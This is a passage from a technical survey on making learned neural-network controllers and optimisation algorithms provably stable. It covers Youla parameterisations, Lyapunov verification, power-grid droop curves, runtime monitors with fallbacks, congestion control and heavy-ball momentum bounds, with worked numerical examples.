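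Wang and Manchester used this for a cart-pole with a 1 kg cart and a pendulum mass anywhere between 0.2 and 2 kg. They designed one linear controller that was stable for the whole range, and calculated that Q could have a gain of up to 60. The REN had about 255,000 parameters. For comparison, they replaced it with an LSTM (a widely used recurrent network with gated memory) and a simple recurrent network with tanh neurons, both the same size as the REN but without a gain limit. They measured performance against the average cost of optimal controllers designed for each exact mass.

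The Youla-REN ended 0.55% above that cost, the LSTM 7.72% and the tanh network 9.31%. When the cart started from a different range of positions than in training, the excess rose to 16.14% for the LSTM and 12.55% for the tanh network, while the Youla-REN stayed close to optimal. A third network, with neurons whose output has no upper limit, produced an unstable loop.

Barbara and colleagues later compared a Youla-REN with a limited gain to an LSTM in the residual arrangement, using a cart-pole with a pole mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. With a light pole, the two behaved almost identically over the training horizon, but the LSTM's loop diverged afterward. The Youla-REN was stable for every mass tested, and its control cost was only slightly higher than that of the best fixed LQG controllers designed with knowledge of the mass.

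These results depend on knowing how wrong the model can be. A mass outside the assumed range or an unmodeled delay can make α larger than the calculation allows. Barbara and colleagues say that estimating this gain tightly for complex systems such as robots remains an open problem.

Nonlinear plants cause a similar problem even when the model is exact. Barbara and colleagues give the example

x(t+1) = 0.5·|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t),

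with a known reference signal left out. The observer copies the plant, but the difference 0.5·|x| − 0.5·|x̂| depends on where x and x̂ are, and so on earlier actions. With a steep enough Q and a constant disturbance, two runs from different starting states never converge.

The state still stays bounded, because the observer's error never exceeds a fixed multiple of the disturbance, whatever actions the controller takes. Barbara and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such plants, that disturbed runs end up in a tube around the undisturbed run whose width is proportional to the disturbance. The full guarantee holds if the controller measures the whole state and the model is exact, because the surprise is then the last disturbance.

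The method needs no separate base controller if the plant is already stable. Galimberti and colleagues apply it to mobile robots that a simple controller already steers to their targets. They add a neural controller that lets the robots avoid obstacles and each other while still settling at their targets. The guarantee covers only stability, so the loss has to encourage avoidance.

### Projection onto matrix inequalities

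The second method does not require a base controller. It gives the network a general form, uses a Lyapunov function to define a set of provably stable weights, and moves the weights back into that set after each gradient step.

The neurons make the loop nonlinear, but the proof uses only the fact that the graph of tanh lies between the lines through the origin with slopes 0 and 1. The designer looks for a quadratic function V of the combined state of plant and controller that decreases at every step, for every set of neuron functions between those lines. This requirement is a matrix inequality in the weights and the coefficients of V.

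The set of weights that satisfy the inequality is generally not convex, because the inequality multiplies weights by unknown coefficients of V. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) replaces the inequality with convex conditions sufficient for stability. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) changes variables so that, for a linear plant, the inequality becomes convex without excluding any weights that satisfied the original. Each projection then involves solving a convex optimisation problem and converting the result back into weights. Training can stop after any projection and leave a stable controller.

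The conversion is lossless relative to the Lyapunov test, but the test itself misses stable controllers. Suppose that a controller has two identical neurons that cancel:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 2·tanh(x(t)) − 2·tanh(x(t)).

The state halves at each step. But the test treats the neurons as two separate unknown functions, so it must allow for one having slope 1 and the other slope 0. In that case the state would grow by a factor of 2.5, so the test rejects the controller. Networks rarely contain an exact cancellation, but neurons that respond to the same signal often partly offset each other. The test also uses only quadratic Lyapunov functions, which excludes additional stable controllers.

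For a nonlinear pendulum of 0.15 kg, Junnarkar and colleagues trained a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) with four neurons and compared it with an eight-neuron network trained by the method of Gu and colleagues. The reward penalised effort but included no term for balance, which the projection ensured. The smaller REN did slightly better. The guaranteed return to balance was slow. The bound on the deviation fell by 0.1% per 0.02-second step, or only 18% over a training run of 200 steps.

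In a second experiment, they replaced the pendulum's equations with a neural network fitted to data and projected the controller's weights onto those that were stable for this fitted model, so the guarantee did not cover the real equations. The true pendulum still came to rest upright from all 49 starting states tested, which were spread over all angles and speeds of up to 8 radians per second. The reward was close to that of a controller projected with the true equations. This is good evidence that the approach works with a small and accurate model (its mean squared error was around 10⁻⁷), but it does not prove that the true pendulum is stable from untested states.

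Projection becomes expensive as networks grow. Wang and colleagues timed Gu's method and their own Youla-REN on a cart-pole with a known mass.

| Neurons | Projection, seconds per epoch | Youla-REN, seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 2.98 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 8.43 | 0.07 |
| 110 | 18.77 | 0.11 |
| 140 | 36.76 | 0.18 |

With seven times as many neurons, each epoch takes six times as long with the Youla-REN and 57 times as long with projection. If the time kept growing as it does between the last two rows, projection would take roughly 20 minutes per epoch at 500 neurons. The projected network also tended to get stuck after its first projection, and its final cost depended more on the initial weights.

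The Youla-REN also has a practical advantage in reinforcement learning without gradients, where the algorithm perturbs the weights at random and keeps the directions that lower the cost. Every perturbed Youla-REN is stable, whereas a projected network would need a projection for each perturbation. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could make their method suitable for learning on real hardware if the model is good enough.

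### Monotone controllers for power grids

In a power grid, the frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when consumption is lower. Batteries and other fast devices can counteract these changes by adjusting the power they supply or absorb. The traditional rule, droop control, makes this adjustment proportional to the frequency deviation. A neural network can learn a curve instead of a straight line, and the system is stable if the curve passes through the origin and never slopes downwards.

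The proof works for a common simplified model. At each location i, let ω be the deviation from the nominal frequency and u(ω) the power that the device absorbs. Then

Mᵢ·dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢ·ωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − (power flowing out through the lines),

where M is the inertia of the rotating machines, D their damping and p the local surplus of power. The line flows depend on the sine of the angle between the machines at the two ends. The model assumes that the lines lose no energy, that voltages stay constant and that the devices respond immediately.

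After a disturbance, the frequency settles at some common deviation ω*. As the Lyapunov function V, take the kinetic energy of the deviations from ω*, ½·Mᵢ·(ωᵢ − ω*)² summed over all locations, plus an energy that measures how far the angles are from their final values. The lines only move energy between locations, so their contributions cancel and leave

dV/dt = −Σ [Dᵢ·(ωᵢ − ω*)² + (ωᵢ − ω*)·(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*))].

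If the curve uᵢ never slopes downwards, the two factors in the last product never have opposite signs. V therefore falls whenever some frequency differs from ω*. The angle part of V behaves like an energy only near the final state, so the guarantee covers a limited region of starting states. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) describes this region as large.

Such a network is simple to build. Its curve consists of straight segments, and the algorithm can learn each slope as the square of an unrestricted number. For example, slopes of 2, 0.5 and 3 on successive segments give a stable controller. Flat segments are also allowed, so the proof still holds when a battery reaches its maximum power.

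The proof requires M, D and the line strengths to be positive but does not use their values. An engineer who has the wrong inertia for every machine still gets a stable grid, whereas a Youla controller with a wrong model may fail. But the proof does depend on the form of the equations. Suppose that the device measures the frequency only every h seconds and keeps its power constant in between. For a single machine without damping and a curve of slope k,

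ω(t+1) = (1 − h·k/M)·ω(t),

which is unstable when k exceeds 2M/h. A rising curve can therefore still be too steep.

In the simulations of *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, the learned curves outperformed linear droop control. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced unstable controllers without the shape constraint but always produced stable ones with it.

Droop control and its learned versions leave a permanent frequency error after a lasting loss of generation. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) removes this error by applying the rising curve to an accumulated quantity, much as the running sum removes the tank's offset. *Leveraging Predictions in Power System Frequency Control* (2023) adds forecasts to a monotone controller while still ensuring that the frequency returns to its nominal value. It tests the method on standard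 grid models with 10 and 50 machines.

The same argument works for voltage in local distribution grids. In a common linear model, the voltages change by X times the change in reactive power (the part of the power that oscillates between source and load), where X is a positive definite matrix. If each device lowers its reactive power at a rate uᵢ(vᵢ), where vᵢ is the local voltage error and uᵢ is a rising curve through the origin, then V = ½·vᵀX⁻¹v falls at the rate Σ vᵢ·uᵢ(vᵢ), which is positive unless every error is zero. The proof again assumes that the devices respond immediately and can supply whatever reactive power the correction needs.

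Each of these curves depends only on a quantity at its own location. The monotone design excludes many stabilising controllers that have memory or combine measurements from several places, but this restriction allows the same proof to cover a grid with any number of devices.

### What stability costs in performance

In Sznaier and Bozdag's tracking example, an unstable controller had the lowest training loss. This partly supports the common objection that a stability guarantee must worsen average performance because it rules out some controllers.

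For a linear plant with an exact model, the Youla form excludes only controllers that fail to stabilise the loop. In practice, the constrained networks often performed better than unconstrained ones. Wang and Manchester's figure of 0.55% is an upper bound on the performance lost to the guarantee in their test, since no controller can beat the optimal one designed with the mass known. The networks without a guarantee were at least 7% worse, which must be due to training, because they could also have reached the optimum. Gu and colleagues report that their projected controllers reached a higher final performance than ordinary policy gradient and needed fewer samples.

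Unconstrained networks may close some of the gap with more training and tuning. When Barbara and colleagues trained LSTMs without a base controller on the cart-pole, some reached a cost similar to the Youla-REN's after many more epochs, but the best of them was unstable in longer runs. They say that longer training runs and more tuning might produce stable LSTMs. The developers of the methods ran all of these comparisons in simulation on small systems, and the Youla controllers had the advantage of a model and a working base controller.

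The guarantee reduces performance when the plant is uncertain, because the small-gain theorem limits Q more than stability requires. The size of the loss depends on the design. Barbara and colleagues let Q react strongly at frequencies where the model error has little effect and weakly elsewhere. Performance was worse without this weighting and much worse with a linear Q. It dropped drastically when they fed the raw measurements to a network with a gain limit. The action affects the raw measurement far more than it affects the surprise, so the theorem limited the gain to 0.15, compared with 1.7 in the Youla form.

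Some of these losses come from the network and its proof. More neurons make a REN more flexible, and a sharper stability test would allow more controllers. Solving the equilibrium equation slows down large RENs, and the parameterisation makes it hard to use sparse structures such as the convolutions in image networks. Errors in the plant model impose a separate limit that no choice of network removes. For the vehicle with an actuator 10% too strong, the gain limit is 6.3 whether the controller is a REN with a million neurons or a single multiplication. Only a better model or a different base controller could raise that limit.

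## Proving a trained controller stable, or overriding it in operation

The methods so far make a controller stable by limiting its parameters before or during training. This isn't always possible, for example when the plant is strongly nonlinear or the network is already trained. The designer can then either look for a proof that the trained network is stable, or run it without a proof and add a second program that overrides it when it is about to fail.

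### Training against counterexamples

A stability proof for a nonlinear loop usually needs a Lyapunov function, which is hard to find by hand. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) trains a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function V, along with the controller. A learner program adjusts both until the Lyapunov conditions hold at a set of sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates them. If it finds one, that state is added to the training samples and the learner runs again. If it proves that no such state exists, training ends with a controller and a stability certificate.

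The learner's loss at a sampled state x is

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt) + V(0)²,

so it penalises a negative V, a rising V and a V that is not zero at the target. Because a low loss at the samples is no proof, the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier, for which Chang and colleagues used dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas. dReal tolerates a small numerical error, but only in one direction. If it reports that there is no violation, there is none. If it reports a violation, the state may only be close to violating a condition, but this does no harm because the state merely becomes another training sample.

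The method produced certificates for tasks such as steering a wheeled vehicle along a path and balancing a humanoid robot. The proved regions were much larger than those from linear or polynomial methods. According to *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023), the controllers were still linear, and only the Lyapunov function V was a neural network.

Wu and colleagues used neural networks for both, with a different verifier. Their networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and the network is linear once those states are fixed. A standard mixed-integer linear programming solver can search all the on/off combinations and rule out most of them in bulk. The plant's equations are not linear, so the verifier encloses them between linear bounds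 on each part of the region.

Each run of this solver is slow, so Wu and colleagues first look for counterexamples with gradient steps and call the solver only after a period of such training. On a pendulum, this took about 8 seconds on average, while using the solver for every counterexample took more than 300 seconds and succeeded in only 80% of runs. The gradient search can miss violations, so the final proof still requires the solver.

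### Checking every state in a box

A verifier can't test states one at a time, because any region contains infinitely many. One way to cover them all is to calculate with intervals instead of single numbers. Take the balancing vehicle whose tilt grows by 20% a step, and give it a controller with two ReLU neurons:

u(t) = −ReLU(x(t)) + ReLU(−x(t)).

For positive tilts the action is −x, so the next tilt is 1.2x − x = 0.2x, and the loop is stable. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and adds the results, without first simplifying the formula.

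Suppose that the tilt is between 0.5 and 1. Then 1.2x is between 0.6 and 1.2, and the action is between −1 and −0.5. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives

−0.4 ≤ x(t+1) ≤ 0.7.

This is correct but loose, since the true range is 0.1 to 0.2. The upper bound of 0.7 combines the largest 1.2x with the weakest action, and no single tilt produces both. To prove that V = x² falls everywhere in the box, the verifier must show that the next tilt is smaller in size than 0.5, the smallest tilt in the box. The bound of 0.7 exceeds 0.5, so the check fails even though the loop is stable.

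The usual remedy is to split the box and check each part.

| Current tilt | Bounds on the next tilt | Decrease proved? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.4 to 0.7 | no |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.15 to 0.4 | yes |
| 0.75 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.45 | yes |

The same method also works when the plant is uncertain. If the growth factor can be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, the upper bounds for the two smaller boxes rise to 0.475 and 0.55. These are still below 0.5 and 0.75, so two boxes are enough to prove the decrease for every plant in that range.

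Splitting can't cover every tilt down to the target. In this example, a box passes only if its upper end is less than 5/3 of its lower end, so the boxes must shrink as they approach zero. Covering tilts from 0.1 to 1 takes five boxes, covering 0.001 to 1 takes fourteen, and no finite number of boxes reaches zero. Verifiers therefore often leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. If the vehicle's verifier leaves out tilts below 0.1, the intervals still show that such a tilt is at most 0.22 one step later. The proof then shows that the tilt eventually stays within 0.22, but not that it returns to zero.

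Chang and colleagues treat deviations inside the excluded neighbourhood as physically insignificant. Wu and colleagues prove that the state reaches this neighbourhood in finite time and keeps returning to it. The state eventually stays within a larger neighbourhood, which the designer can make as small as desired by shrinking the excluded one.

The number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of state variables. With ten slices per variable, two variables give 100 boxes, six give a million and twelve give a trillion. Tighter bounds allow larger boxes, so fewer are needed. In the vehicle example, a verifier can also use the fact that the next tilt changes by 0.2 for each unit of current tilt. It starts from the middle of the box, where the next tilt is 0.15, and adds or subtracts 0.2 × 0.25. This gives exactly 0.1 to 0.2, and the original box passes without a split.

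*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds on the second and third derivatives of the Lyapunov network for this purpose. The method checks many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor and splits those that fail. It worked on six simulated systems with disturbances, and was much faster than verifiers that bound only the function's values or run on ordinary processors. The computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables, and according to the paper, verification can eventually become intractable.

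### The region that a proof covers

A starting state in a box can be unsafe even if V falls at every state in the box, because the state can leave the box while V falls. The earlier loop with the matrix M, whose rows are (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), has the Lyapunov function V = x₁² + 400·x₂². Suppose a verifier has checked only the states with both variables between −1 and 1. V falls at all of them except the target, but the state (0, 1) moves to (10, 0.5), which is outside the region the verifier checked.

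The proof therefore covers only the states with V below 1. Every state outside the box has V above 1, so a loop that starts below 1 can't leave the box. The covered states form a thin ellipse in which x₂ never exceeds 0.05, and its area is about 4% of the box. A loop's region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which it returns to its target. The proof shows that the ellipse is part of this region, which for this linear loop is the whole plane.

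Wu and colleagues use the same solver to find the corresponding limit on V for their networks. The table shows their averages for controllers that started from a linear design. The last column gives the volume of the proved region divided by the volume of the box in which the Lyapunov conditions hold.

| System | State variables | Time | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8 seconds | 11% |
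| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 10 seconds | 22% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | up to 1.6 hours | 0.1% |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 13 hours | 0.02% |

These results were strong for 2023. On the pendulum, the proved region was more than four times as large as the best alternative's. On the cart-pole and the drone, none of the four alternative methods found a proof within the time limits of 2 and 24 hours. Some failed because the verifier found a counterexample, and others because it ran out of time. A timeout leaves the designer with a controller that may be stable but has no certificate, and doesn't show where to improve it.

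*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) applies dReal to a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air, a system with three state variables. The solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions over the whole region it was given. A numerical calculation suggested that the Lyapunov function also decreases over a larger region, so the controller probably recovers from more starting states than the certificate covers. This calculation is not a proof, so the designer must still rely on tests outside the certified set.

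All of these proofs concern a model of the plant. If the real drone has a delay missing from its equations, the certificate is still mathematically correct but may not apply to the drone. Including ranges for uncertain parameters, as in the vehicle example, protects against errors within those ranges. But each uncertain parameter adds a dimension to the box, which makes a timeout more likely.

### Worst-case bounds in the training reward

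Some plants have no usable model, so the verifier can check only the controller's individual decisions. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) did this for internet congestion control, with a system later renamed Canopy.

An internet sender's congestion window limits how many packets it can have in transit at once. If the window is too large, packets wait in queues and some get lost, and if it is too small, part of the link's capacity goes unused. Cubic, a widely used rule, sets the window mainly in response to lost packets. Orca, a learned controller, uses a neural network to periodically multiply Cubic's window by a factor between ¼ and 4. Orca often performs well, but Yang and colleagues found that errors of at most 5% in the measured delay could make it leave most of a link unused. In another test, without added errors, Orca repeatedly cut the window to less than half of Cubic's value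 even though the queue was short.

They specified three properties:

- If all recent queueing delays are in the top quarter of their range, the window must not grow.
- If all recent delays are in the bottom quarter, the window must not shrink.
- An error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

One version of the controller was trained on the two delay rules and another on the rule about measurement errors. During training, a verifier divides the relevant range of delays into five slices and uses interval arithmetic to bound the window that the network could choose in each. The score for a slice is the share of that interval that the rule allows. For example, if the window must not grow and its change lies between −6 and +2 packets, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. The training reward is three quarters Orca's usual reward and one quarter this score. A pass-or-fail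 score would give the algorithm little to learn from, because a network close to passing would get the same zero as one far from it.

When Yang and colleagues trained Orca in the ordinary way, its usual reward rose while its verifier score fell, so training for average performance was making the worst case worse.

Tests of the 2024 version of Canopy used 18 synthetic and 4 recorded patterns of changing bandwidth. Canopy's 95th percentile of delay, which only the slowest 5% exceed, was 7% to 78% lower than Orca's, with the larger reductions on links with large buffers. On the recorded patterns, Canopy used 7.5% less capacity than Orca with large buffers and 5% more with small ones. Its 95th percentile of delay was 13% to 84% lower than Cubic's. It used 2% to 7% more capacity than Vegas, an older rule that reacts to delay. BBR, a more recent rule from Google, used slightly more capacity than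 Canopy in most settings but had longer delays. With 5% noise in the delay measurements, capacity use fell by as much as 18% for Orca and by at most 2% for the version of Canopy trained for robustness.

Like the penalties on unstable gains, the score pushes the network towards the property without ensuring it. To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues ran a finer check with 50 slices at every step of the tests. For the delay rules, all 50 slices passed at 50% to 71% of the steps, two to six times as often as with Orca. For the rule about measurement errors, the range was 44% to 70%, compared with less than 5% for Orca. Some of the failures may be due to loose bounds rather than real violations. A pass covers only changes in the delay, because the verifier keeps the other inputs at their observed values.

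The delay rules also apply to single decisions, not the closed loop. A controller that never changed its window would satisfy both, even if the window were so large that the queue was always full. Proving that the queue stays short would require a model of how the network responds, and Yang and colleagues leave such properties to future work. Verification also slowed training to about a fifth of Orca's speed.

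### A monitor and a trusted fallback

A designer without a stability proof for the learned controller can rely on a fallback, a simpler controller with a known region of attraction. A monitor lets the learned controller act as long as the fallback could still recover the system. The stability proof then has to cover only the monitor and the fallback, whatever the learned controller does.

The difficulty is in the timing. Take again the balancing vehicle with a motor that can change the tilt by at most 1 a step, so that the fallback can recover only from tilts below 5. A monitor that switches at 4.5 sounds cautious. But if the tilt is 4.4 and the learned controller pushes the wrong way, the next tilt is

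1.2 × 4.4 + 1 = 6.28,

and the fallback comes too late. To allow for one wrong action, the monitor must switch at 3.33. If it takes one step longer to react, it must switch at 1.94, which leaves the learned controller a much smaller range to work in.

The monitor can interfere less if it predicts the effect of each proposed action and blocks only those that would take the tilt to 5 or beyond, but it then depends more on the model. If the tilt really grows by 25% a step, the fallback can recover only from tilts below 4, and the monitor will approve actions that lead to a fall. Even if the model has the growth rate right, disturbances of up to 0.5 a step in either direction mean that the fallback can guarantee recovery only from tilts below 2.5. Calibrating the threshold on recorded data, as in conformal methods, limits the probability of such mistakes but does not rule them out.

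### Rejecting unstable gains

Some learning algorithms keep changing a controller's gains during operation. Switching between gains can make the loop diverge even when each set is stable on its own. Ng and Kim, in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, therefore designed a monitor that checks proposed gains together with the recent past.

Let D(t) be the closed-loop matrix at step t, so that without disturbances the next state is D(t) times the current one. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any state. Ng and Kim require the product of the closed-loop matrices over any N consecutive steps to have a largest singular value of at most 1 − ε. The effect of any single disturbance then shrinks by at least that factor every N steps, although a single matrix may still lengthen the state temporarily.

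When the learning algorithm proposes new gains with closed-loop matrix D̂, the monitor checks N products:

D̂·D(t−1)···D(t−N+1),
D̂²·D(t−1)···D(t−N+2),
and so on up to D̂^N.

If all the products meet the limit, the new gains take effect. Otherwise the loop keeps its current gains. Checking so many products ensures that the new gains would be safe to keep for two, three or more steps, since the monitor may reject every later proposal.

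In the earlier switching example, one matrix has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and the other has rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). With N = 9 and ε = 0.1, the monitor accepts a change from one to the other only after the current matrix has been in use for at least eight steps. With N = 8 or less, it rejects every change, even though slow switching would be harmless. A larger N lets the monitor accept more changes, but each proposal takes longer to check.

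Ng and Kim prove that, with their monitor, the state remains bounded under bounded disturbances for any learning algorithm if the initial gains are stable and the proposed gains have some upper limit. In their first simulation, an algorithm tried to alternate at every step between two matrices whose eigenvalues were all 0.9. Without the monitor, the state grew roughly a hundredfold every two steps. With the monitor and N = 150, the matrices switched only about every 140 steps and the state stayed small.

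Their second simulation involves a rare failure that the designers had not planned for. A learning algorithm adjusted the controller of a Boeing 747 to changes in the accuracy of its sensors. The algorithm estimated the variance of the sensor noise by gradient steps, and each step had a small chance of making the estimate negative. When that happened, the program that computed the gains produced ones that made the aircraft's filter ignore all measurements. Without the monitor, the simulated aircraft then went into growing oscillations. With it, the flight stayed stable because the monitor rejected the faulty gains. The monitor needed no information about the bug, since it checked only the resulting matrices.

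Ng and Kim's proof guarantees that the state stays finite, but its bound on the state contains a factor that grows exponentially with N. For their first simulation, the formula gives a bound above 10^150, which is too large to be a useful limit on the state.

The monitor also requires the plant's matrices. If the plant can be any of k known matrices at each step, the monitor can check every possible sequence of length N, but there are k^N of them. For two matrices and N = 150, that is more than 10^45 sequences. Ng and Kim note that a change of coordinates often makes a very small N sufficient, sometimes N = 1.

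### Blending two controllers

Instead of switching, the designer can mix the actions of the learned controller and the fallback. But, as with averaged gains, a fixed mix of two stable linear controllers can be unstable. Shen, Wierman and Qu (2024), in *Combining Model-based Controller and ML Advice via Convex Reparameterization*, avoid this by making both controllers react to the "natural state", the state the plant would have reached without any control. This state depends only on the starting state and the disturbances, so mixing the actions can't create new feedback. The Youla form uses surprises in much the same way.

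With the natural state as input, the program can simulate each controller as if it were alone. If both receive fixed weights, the state of the real plant is the weighted average of the two simulated states. Let R be the largest deviation that the designer wants to allow, and let F be a limit that the fallback never exceeds by itself. At each step, the learned controller gets the full weight as long as its simulated deviation z is at most R. Otherwise its weight is

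λ = (R − F)/(z − F),

and the fallback gets the rest. For example, if F = 2, R = 12 and the learned controller alone would have reached 52, then λ = 10/50 = 0.2. The average deviation is at most 0.2 × 52 + 0.8 × 2 = 12, exactly the limit.

Because λ changes over time, the real state can differ from this average. Shen and colleagues prove the bound

|x(t)| ≤ R + 2·C·U·‖B‖/(1 − ρ²),

where U is the largest action, ‖B‖ measures its effect on the plant, and C and ρ describe how fast the plant's own motion decays. They also prove that the extra cost compared with the learned controller is at most proportional to the sum of 1 − λ over all steps. If the learned controller never exceeds R, the blend simply follows it. An earlier method reduced the learned controller's weight almost to zero and kept it there, whereas here the weight can rise again. In a simulation with a learned controller that was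 periodically unstable, it did so repeatedly, and the state stayed below the bound.

The stability claim is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem assumes that the plant is stable without control and that actions are limited. Under those assumptions, no controller could make the state grow without limit. For example, if the plant x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + u(t) + w(t) starts at zero, and actions and disturbances are at most 1 in magnitude, even the worst controller keeps the deviation below 20. The fallback u = −0.9·x keeps it within 1. The theorem's last term is 10.5, so the theorem improves on the trivial limit of 20 only if R is below about 9.5.

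The basic method also requires an exact linear model. Shen and colleagues extend it to plants with a small unknown nonlinear part, but with a performance penalty that grows with the size of the error and the length of the run. The theorem does not cover unstable plants such as the balancing vehicle, because their natural state grows without limit.

### Searching for the worst case

Some systems are too complicated for any of these guarantees. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) studies three learned controllers for computer networks. Sage controls congestion, Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, and Park distributes jobs among servers. A formal proof for Sage would have to model its neural network together with the operating system's handling of packets over hundreds of round trips.

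The ReGuard system searches for conditions in which a controller performs far worse than it could. It maximises the performance gap between the controller and the best of several established methods under the same conditions, because searching for poor performance alone would mostly find network outages, where every controller fails. A reinforcement learning algorithm varies the conditions, such as bandwidth or the timing of jobs, within limits that the network's operator considers realistic.

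The gaps can be very large. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's because Sage slowed down sharply after each loss. When bursts of large jobs preceded a stream of small ones, Park sent 97% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast servers stood idle.

ReGuard then compares the controller's decisions with those of the method that did better, and derives rules for when to intervene. One rule for Park detects when a small job arrives while a slow server has a backlog and a fast one has room, and further rules then steer Park towards the fast servers. For Sage, a rule can raise or lower the sending rate by a fixed amount. If no rule applies, the learned controller's action goes through unchanged.

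After deriving the first rules, Hè and colleagues ran the search again on the protected controller and learned new rules from all the cases found so far. The table shows the average performance gaps before protection and after three such rounds. Pensieve's gap is on a logarithmic scale.

| Controller | Normal conditions | Worst conditions found | Worst found after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
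| Pensieve | 1.09 | 4.84 | 1.24 |
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 2.4% |

Park's gap was 33.5% at the start of the repeated rounds, compared with 43.5% in the main comparison. The first set of rules alone removed 79% to 85% of each gap. It also helped under difficult conditions generated by other search methods, which suggests that the rules correct general flaws and not just the cases in the training data. The rules slightly improved performance under normal conditions, whereas retraining on difficult cases often damaged it and, in one comparison, made Sage's normal gap 15 times as large.

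Hè and colleagues give a theorem about the search, but it is a different kind of guarantee from a stability proof:

gap found ≥ true worst gap − ε − δ.

ε is the amount by which the search fell short of the worst conditions it could have found, and δ is the error from using a few established methods in place of the best possible controller. If both were known to be 5 percentage points for Sage, its true worst gap would be at most 73.8%. But the theorem does not give their values, and a search that gets stuck early has a large ε without any sign of it in the output. The search does establish a lower limit on the worst gap, because the controller actually performed that badly in the conditions found. A Lyapunov certificate, by contrast, rules out failure for every state it covers.

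The small gaps after three rounds are encouraging but not conclusive, because they come from the same kind of search that produced the rules. A failure that this search tends to miss would go undetected, and no rule would guard against it. The rules also react only to the controller's current inputs, so if two situations produce the same inputs but need opposite corrections, the override can make one of them worse.

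## Learned optimisation algorithms with worst-case bounds

Many programs solve nearly the same optimisation problem over and over. A drone's flight computer, for example, may plan its next actions many times a second by minimising an objective function that changes only with the drone's position and speed. It usually uses an iterative algorithm, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step.

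A learned optimisation algorithm forms a feedback loop with the function it minimises. It uses the function's slope at the current point to move to a new point, where it measures the slope again. The step sizes act as gains, and developers can learn them from sample problems, which is called learning to optimise. Training usually minimises the average error after a fixed number of steps, so the learned algorithm can diverge on a rare problem, as a learned controller can.

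### Momentum on a quadratic

Gradient descent with momentum, also called the heavy-ball method, moves downhill and repeats part of its previous move:

x(t+1) = x(t) − α·f′(x(t)) + β·(x(t) − x(t−1)).

Here α is the step size and β the momentum. If f is the quadratic ½·h·x², its slope is h·x, where h is the curvature. The loop is then linear, and its eigenvalues are the roots of

λ² − (1 + β − αh)·λ + β = 0.

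By the Jury conditions, the algorithm converges exactly when

|β| < 1 and 0 < αh < 2(1 + β).

With β = 0.9, αh must stay below 3.8. Suppose the training problems have curvatures of up to 7 and training returns α = 0.5. At a curvature of 7, αh is 3.5 and the error shrinks by about 5% per step. At a curvature of 10, αh is 5 and the error grows 2.8-fold per step. Capping α below 0.38 prevents this growth for every curvature up to 10.

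A quadratic function of many variables splits into independent directions, each with its own curvature, and one steep direction is enough to cause divergence. With α = 0.5, a starting error of one millionth in a direction of curvature 10 grows past 1 after 14 steps.

The cap slows convergence very little here. Whenever αh lies between about 0.003 and 3.797, the error shrinks in the long run by the same factor, √0.9, at each step. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.37 therefore slows convergence only in almost flat directions, with curvatures below about 0.007.

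### When the curvature changes along the way

Most functions are not quadratic, and for them the cap does not guarantee convergence. Let f(x) be 5x² for positive x and 3.25x² for negative x. Its curvature is 10 on the right and 6.5 on the left, so α = 0.37 and β = 0.9 satisfy the condition on both sides. But when the algorithm starts at rest at x = 1, it moves to −2.7, 0.46, 1.60, −3.29, 0.23 and 2.56, and the swings grow by about 60% every three steps. The point keeps crossing zero, so the loop switches between two matrices that are each stable, as it did when the tank's gains alternated.

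A Lyapunov function gives a cap that does cover such functions. Let L be the largest curvature, measure f from its minimum, and set

V(t) = f(x(t)) + (β/2α)·(x(t) − x(t−1))².

The second term is like the kinetic energy of a rolling ball. Each step lowers V by at least (1 − β − αL/2)/α times the squared length of the move. This factor is positive if αL is below 2(1 − β), so the algorithm then converges on every function whose curvature lies between some positive number and L. With β = 0.9 and L = 10, α must be below 0.02, which is one nineteenth of the limit for quadratic functions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and sharper proofs guarantee convergence for somewhat larger α.

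The same gap affects the best-known choice of parameters, Boris Polyak's values of α and β, which converge fastest on quadratics with curvatures between μ and L. *Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics* (Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč, 2026) proves that these values work for every smooth strongly convex function (roughly, one whose curvature stays between μ and L) only if the condition number κ = L/μ is below 9 + 4√5, or about 17.9. For any larger κ, there is a function on which the error grows exponentially. When κ is very large, the error can grow by about 71% a step.

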